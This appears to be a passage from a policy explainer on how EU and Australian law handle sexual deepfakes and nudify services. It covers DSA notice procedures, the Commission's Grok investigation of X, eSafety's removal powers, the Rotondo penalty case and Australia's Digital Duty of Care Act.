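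A check on the first morning shows that most operators had not withdrawn from the EU voluntarily, but it cannot show whether enforcement will work. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Regulators who cannot reach an offshore operator may therefore have more success with its suppliers. Under EU product safety law, authorities can also require that access to a website be restricted as a last resort, if the risk is serious and the operator ignores an order.

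### How a complaint travels under the Digital Services Act

Suppose the man in the earlier example posts the fake nude on a social network, and his colleague wants it taken down. The DSA relies on other EU law and the laws of member states, including civil law, to define illegal content. Even in a country where no criminal offence covers the image, she may be able to rely on data protection law or her right to control the use of her likeness.

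A victim begins by sending the platform a notice. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires every hosting service, large or small, to provide an easy electronic way to do this. The notice should give the exact web address of the image and explain why it is illegal. The platform must then decide on the notice in a timely, careful and objective way, and tell the victim the result.

The rules on liability put pressure on hosts to act. A host is not normally liable for illegal material its users upload, but it can lose this protection if it knows about the material and does not remove it promptly. A clear notice can give it that knowledge. The protection applies less clearly to Grok's images, since users did not upload them.

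"Promptly" has no fixed meaning in hours. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026), a policy brief for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, contrasts this with new rules in the United States and United Kingdom that require removal within 48 hours. It also objects that the EU system depends on victims finding and reporting the images.

A "trusted flagger" can take over part of this work. This is an organisation, such as a victims' hotline, whose expertise and independence a national regulator has recognised. Platforms must give its notices priority, but they still decide whether to remove the image. If the platform refuses, the colleague can use the platform's internal complaints system and then an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Small platforms are exempt from the rules on trusted flaggers, internal complaints and dispute bodies.

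An order from a court or other authority is stronger. Article 9 of the DSA sets out what a valid order must contain and requires the platform to report what it did in response, but the power to issue the order has to come from another law. Article 23 of the Directive requires member states to provide that power by June 2027. Authorities must be able to order hosting services to remove publicly accessible sexual deepfakes or, if removal is not feasible, to direct other companies, such as internet providers, to block access. Platforms and the people who posted the material must be able to challenge the order in court.

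Article 23 uses the definitions in Article 5 of the Directive, which leave it unclear whether images that show only nudity are covered. Article 23 does not set a deadline in hours either.

### What the largest platforms must do

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. At least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on risk, they must assess how their services might contribute to harms such as gender-based violence and the spread of illegal content. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission supervises them and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

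Shultz and colleagues complain that these duties apply only to the largest companies, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites known for this kind of material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another category covers 22 members whose biography or portrait appeared beside links to nudify tools. The total of 50 also includes members found through old search results for pages that may have disappeared or may never have contained a fake.

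Even so, people often reach small sites through large companies. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta for information on how they were preventing the spread of nudify apps. The requests did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Mantzarlis, however, found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites. According to Marsh, Meta blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and is suing one company that advertised such tools.

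Outside researchers can help test whether such measures work, because the DSA gives them a right to certain public data. AlgorithmWatch requested data to study nudify tools. Apple and Google provided it, but X refused, arguing that the group had not shown a link to the risks covered by the DSA.

### The investigation of X over Grok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026. It suspected that X had not properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service, including the spread of manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. It also suspected that X had not submitted a risk assessment before launching the features. According to Marsh, X blamed users for what they asked Grok to do. That is at best a partial defence, since the DSA requires a platform to consider how people will foreseeably misuse its features.

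The investigation still appears to be open. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) calls it a "critical stress test" of how the law works in practice and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or simply has to enforce the rules it already has.

Two other developments involving X are easy to confuse with this case. The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025, before the Grok episode, partly for denying researchers access to data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to remedy DSA breaches (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Such plans follow a finding that a company has broken the law, so this one most likely relates to the 2025 fine.

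DSA investigations can be slow. The Commission opened one into Meta in April 2024 but did not announce preliminary findings about scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now reply before any final decision. If the Commission rules against X, it can impose a fine, and EU law also allows it to order X to change the image feature or switch it off, according to Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*.

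The AI Office can now also take separate action under the ban on nudification. It cannot apply the ban to what Grok did in January, but it can act if Grok's current safeguards are inadequate. It may not be able to reuse evidence from the existing investigation, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

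## How does Australia's eSafety Commissioner act against images and nudify services?

eSafety can order people, websites and hosting companies to take down a sexual deepfake within 24 hours, and can ask a court to penalise anyone who posts one or ignores an order. Until late 2026 it had no power aimed at nudify services themselves, so it relied on rules meant to protect children. The Digital Duty of Care Act 2026, which Parliament passed on 25 November, lets it restrict access to services that mainly produce fake nudes.

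### From complaint to penalty

Suppose the colleague in the earlier example lives in Australia and finds the fake nude on a social network. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, she can complain to eSafety herself or authorise someone to do it for her. If she does not know who posted the image, she only has to say so. Unlike a victim of online bullying, she does not have to complain to the platform first.

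The picture has to be an "intimate image". According to Justice Longbottom's (2025) summary of the definition in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, this covers a still or moving image that depicts, or appears to depict, a person undressed or in a sexual act of a kind not ordinarily done in public. It also covers images of the genital area, even when covered by underwear. The words "appears to depict" extend the definition to deepfakes. The definition doesn't cover fake audio, but the federal criminal offence does.

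The definition also depends on whether a reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances. A similar test had hampered the old criminal offence, but in the Rotondo case the judge accepted that the fakes met the definition, apparently because of the scenes they showed, regardless of where the original photographs came from. Rotondo had admitted liability, however, so he did not contest the point. The test could matter more for fake bikini pictures like many of those Grok produced, since people wear bikinis in public.

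Section 75 prohibits posting an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to post one. It applies if the person who posts the image or the person depicted ordinarily lives in Australia. eSafety does not have to prove that the image caused harm, and someone who claims to have had consent must point to evidence of it. The section covers threats made for any purpose, whereas the Directive covers only threats meant to coerce. Like the federal offence, section 75 does not cover making a fake and keeping it private.

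If eSafety is satisfied that the colleague did not consent, it can send a removal notice to the platform or website (section 77), the person who posted the image (section 78) or the company that hosts it (section 79). The recipient has 24 hours to comply unless eSafety allows longer. Under section 83, eSafety can also give the poster a remedial direction, which orders specific steps to prevent another breach, such as deleting every copy.

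eSafety can issue small fines, called infringement notices, on its own authority, but only a court can impose a civil penalty. The maximum for an individual is 500 "penalty units", a measure whose value rises over time. In early 2023 this came to A$137,500. Each day of disobeying an order counts as a separate breach, so the theoretical maximum grows quickly. Most complaints never get this far, since eSafety resolves the great majority informally.

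### The case against Antonio Rotondo

Rotondo's case was the first in which eSafety sought a civil penalty under the Act. He found photographs of people online and uploaded them to a webpage that turned them into naked or semi-naked images. Between November 2022 and May 2023, he posted 12 deepfakes of six people living in Australia on a website devoted to such material.

On 5 May 2023, after the first six posts, eSafety emailed him a remedial direction and a removal notice for two of the images. He replied that evening that he was not an Australian resident, that the notice "means nothing to me" and that eSafety should get an arrest warrant. He then posted six more deepfakes, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice, and sent eSafety a link to four of them. He also ignored two infringement notices of about A$3,300 each.

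Rotondo came to Australia on holiday on 10 October 2023. eSafety started the court case nine days later, and on 27 October police arrested him over other matters. The following week he gave eSafety his consent and login details, which let its investigators remove the images themselves. The first two images had been online for almost a year.

Rotondo argued that the images were not defamatory and that he had posted them on a pornography site rather than social media. The judge held that neither point mattered under the Act. None of the six people gave evidence about the effect on them, but one had written in a complaint to eSafety, "I feel violated, vulnerable and completely without agency", while acknowledging that the video was clearly fake.

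eSafety asked for between A$400,000 and A$450,000. The judge settled on less:

| Breach | Number | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in November and December 2022 | 5 | A$15,000 | A$75,000 |
| Post in March 2023 | 1 | A$18,500 | A$18,500 |
| Posts in May 2023, after the notice | 6 | A$35,000 | A$210,000 |
| Ignoring the removal notice and the remedial direction | 2 | A$20,000 | A$40,000 |
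| **All breaches** | | | **A$343,500** |

The odd figure for March probably reflects a rise in the value of a penalty unit that January. A$15,000 and A$18,500 are each about 13.5% of the maximum that applied at the time. The share rises to about 25% for the later posts because Rotondo made them in what the judge called "deliberate defiance of the Act".

A civil penalty is mainly meant to deter, and the judge tried to set a sum that would do this without being oppressive. Rotondo said he had no money. He offered no evidence, but the judge accepted that he was not well-resourced. His eventual help in removing the images counted significantly in his favour, since they would probably never have come down without it. eSafety suggested that deterrence mattered more because this was the first case of its kind, but the judge rejected that as a reason for a higher penalty.

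The penalty for disobeying eSafety can be far below the maximum. In one case, a man ignored a removal notice for 175 days, so the theoretical maximum for that breach alone was over A$26 million. The judge treated it as one continuing course of conduct, as eSafety had proposed, and set the penalty at A$20,000, less than the penalty for a single post the man made after the notice. His total penalty of A$343,500 does not include an earlier fine for contempt of court.

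The case shows that Australian law applies to offenders abroad but is hard to enforce until they have some reason to cooperate. Rotondo's claim to live elsewhere was no defence, because the people depicted lived in Australia. But he could ignore eSafety for five months, and he came within its reach when he chose to holiday in Australia. The judge thought the images would otherwise have stayed up, which suggests that the website was unlikely to remove them. Someone who never travels to Australia and uses an uncooperative website may face no consequences.

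### Pushing nudify services out

The Rotondo case did not involve the operator of the webpage that made his images. Section 75 applies to people who post images, and a nudify service usually only returns the image to its user. To act against the services, eSafety turned to the industry codes and standards under the Online Safety Act. Industry bodies draft the codes, which become binding when eSafety registers them. If eSafety finds a code inadequate, it can write a standard itself.

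One set of these rules requires companies to deal with the worst illegal content, including child sexual exploitation material. A newer set is meant to keep children away from pornography and other age-restricted material. According to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025), three of the newer codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026. The maximum penalty for an individual is A$9.9 million, which is the figure the law firm gives. The maximum for a company is five times that, A$49.5 million, which is the figure eSafety usually quotes.

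In September 2025, eSafety took action against the provider of nudify services that people had used on Australian schoolchildren. Julie Inman Grant, then the Commissioner, said eSafety would seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if the provider continued to break the rules, according to the regulator. On 27 November, the UK-based company restricted Australians' access to its three services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*.

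SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reported that Inman Grant expected the withdrawal to have "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who became victims. It also reported that about 100,000 Australians had been visiting the services each month. Digital Policy Alert gives the same figure for visits rather than visitors, which could mean far fewer people.

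eSafety reported in 2026 that the three services that had withdrawn were back under a new owner, with mandatory age checks. These checks may make it harder for a 15-year-old to make a fake nude of a classmate, but they do not stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a child. Other rules do forbid the service to produce a fake nude from that photograph. The codes gave eSafety leverage mainly over the protection of children, so a service could satisfy the age-check rules and still make fake nudes of women for adult customers.

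eSafety's next target was another major nudify service, which it declined to name so as not to advertise it. Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks* reported that the provider was based in Argentina and had not responded when eSafety contacted it after the newer codes took effect. eSafety gave it 14 days to comply. If it did not, eSafety could seek a civil penalty or order search engines to stop listing the site. The second option is probably the more useful against a company with no presence in Australia, because the search engines do have one.

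### The new power over nudify services

In September 2025, the Australian government promised to restrict access to nudify tools. It said in *Taking stand against abusive technology* that this would address gaps in the law on preventing such abuse. The resulting restrictions are part of the Digital Duty of Care Act.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published a year later, set out how the power would work. eSafety would need to be satisfied on reasonable grounds that an app or website was designed or used mainly to generate "fake nude material". It could then order an app store to remove the app, or a search engine to remove links to the service. The order could also cover advertising for the service and information about it. The company would have 24 hours to comply, unless eSafety allowed longer, and could ask a tribunal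 to review the decision.

The draft set a maximum penalty of 6,000 penalty units for ignoring such an order, 12 times the maximum Rotondo faced for each breach. At the 2025 value of a penalty unit, the proposed maximum is about A$2 million for an individual and A$9.9 million for a company.

The draft did not provide for orders to the nudify service itself or for blocking its website, so anyone who knew the address could still have visited the site. The Act as passed lets eSafety issue blocking notices as well as removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The blocking notices probably go to internet service providers, as they do elsewhere in the Online Safety Act. Blocking will stop casual users, but a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, generally gets around it.

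Unlike the codes, this power does not depend on any link to children. It also does not require the operator's cooperation, which eSafety had failed to get from the Argentine provider. Its main limit is the word "predominantly", which appears in both the draft and Telecompaper's description of the Act. Most people use Grok for other things, so the power would not cover it, however many sexualised images it made. The EU's ban is broader in this respect because it also covers general-purpose systems that lack adequate safeguards.

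eSafety can still order X to remove individual Grok images that meet the definition of an intimate image. But it has to deal with them one by one, and Grok produced images by the million in January.

The draft also introduced a "link deletion notice" for intimate images. Once eSafety had issued a removal notice for an image, it could order a search engine to stop linking to the image within 24 hours. In the Rotondo case, the images would have stayed on the website, but this power would have helped by making them harder to find by searching for the victims' names. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a November report on the bill, still lists link deletion notices among the bill's main provisions, along with removal notices for fake nude material and higher penalties.

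Under the draft, these powers would start the day after the Act received Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law. Telecompaper has since reported that the new powers over nudify services and the higher penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices are in effect.

### The general duty of care

The rest of the Act starts later, including its central part, the Digital Duty of Care, which takes effect in a year and replaces the existing patchwork of codes, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). eSafety will therefore have to rely on the codes until late 2027 for anything the new notices do not cover.

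The duty requires companies to reduce foreseeable harm before it occurs. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reported that services must address risks from their features and tools as well as their content, and that they have additional obligations towards users under 18. The bill also covered risk assessments, complaints procedures and researchers' access to data, which makes it similar to the EU's Digital Services Act.

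The duty matters for sexual deepfakes mainly because it covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps. A company that adds an image generator to its social network will have to consider how people are likely to use it. The duty could apply to a future service like Grok that the power over nudify services doesn't cover, though much depends on how eSafety and the courts interpret "seriously harmful material".

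The government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. To get the bill through the Senate, it agreed to the Greens' demand for 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43.

The conservative opposition voted against the bill. In a statement on the September draft, *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia objected that the draft did too little to protect free speech and journalism and left too much power with the communications minister. The party's leader, Angus Taylor, later called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

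David Brat, the US ambassador, argued more specifically that if the law defines harm vaguely and the penalties are enormous, platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe. They risk a fine for leaving up harmful posts but lose very little by removing harmless ones.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese defended the law in more general terms, telling Parliament it would protect children and society by "placing the onus on the tech platforms". eSafety answered the free speech warning more directly, arguing that internet companies depend on users' engagement to make money, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*. That gives platforms a reason to keep popular material online, but less reason to keep a post that few people will see, because the lost advertising revenue is trivial compared with even a small risk of a fine.

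The objection is much weaker against the power over nudify services, which targets tools for making fake nudes, not opinions. Read literally, though, an order under the September draft to remove "information about" a nudify service might require a search engine to hide a news article investigating that service. eSafety would have little reason to do this, and the search engine could challenge the order before the tribunal.
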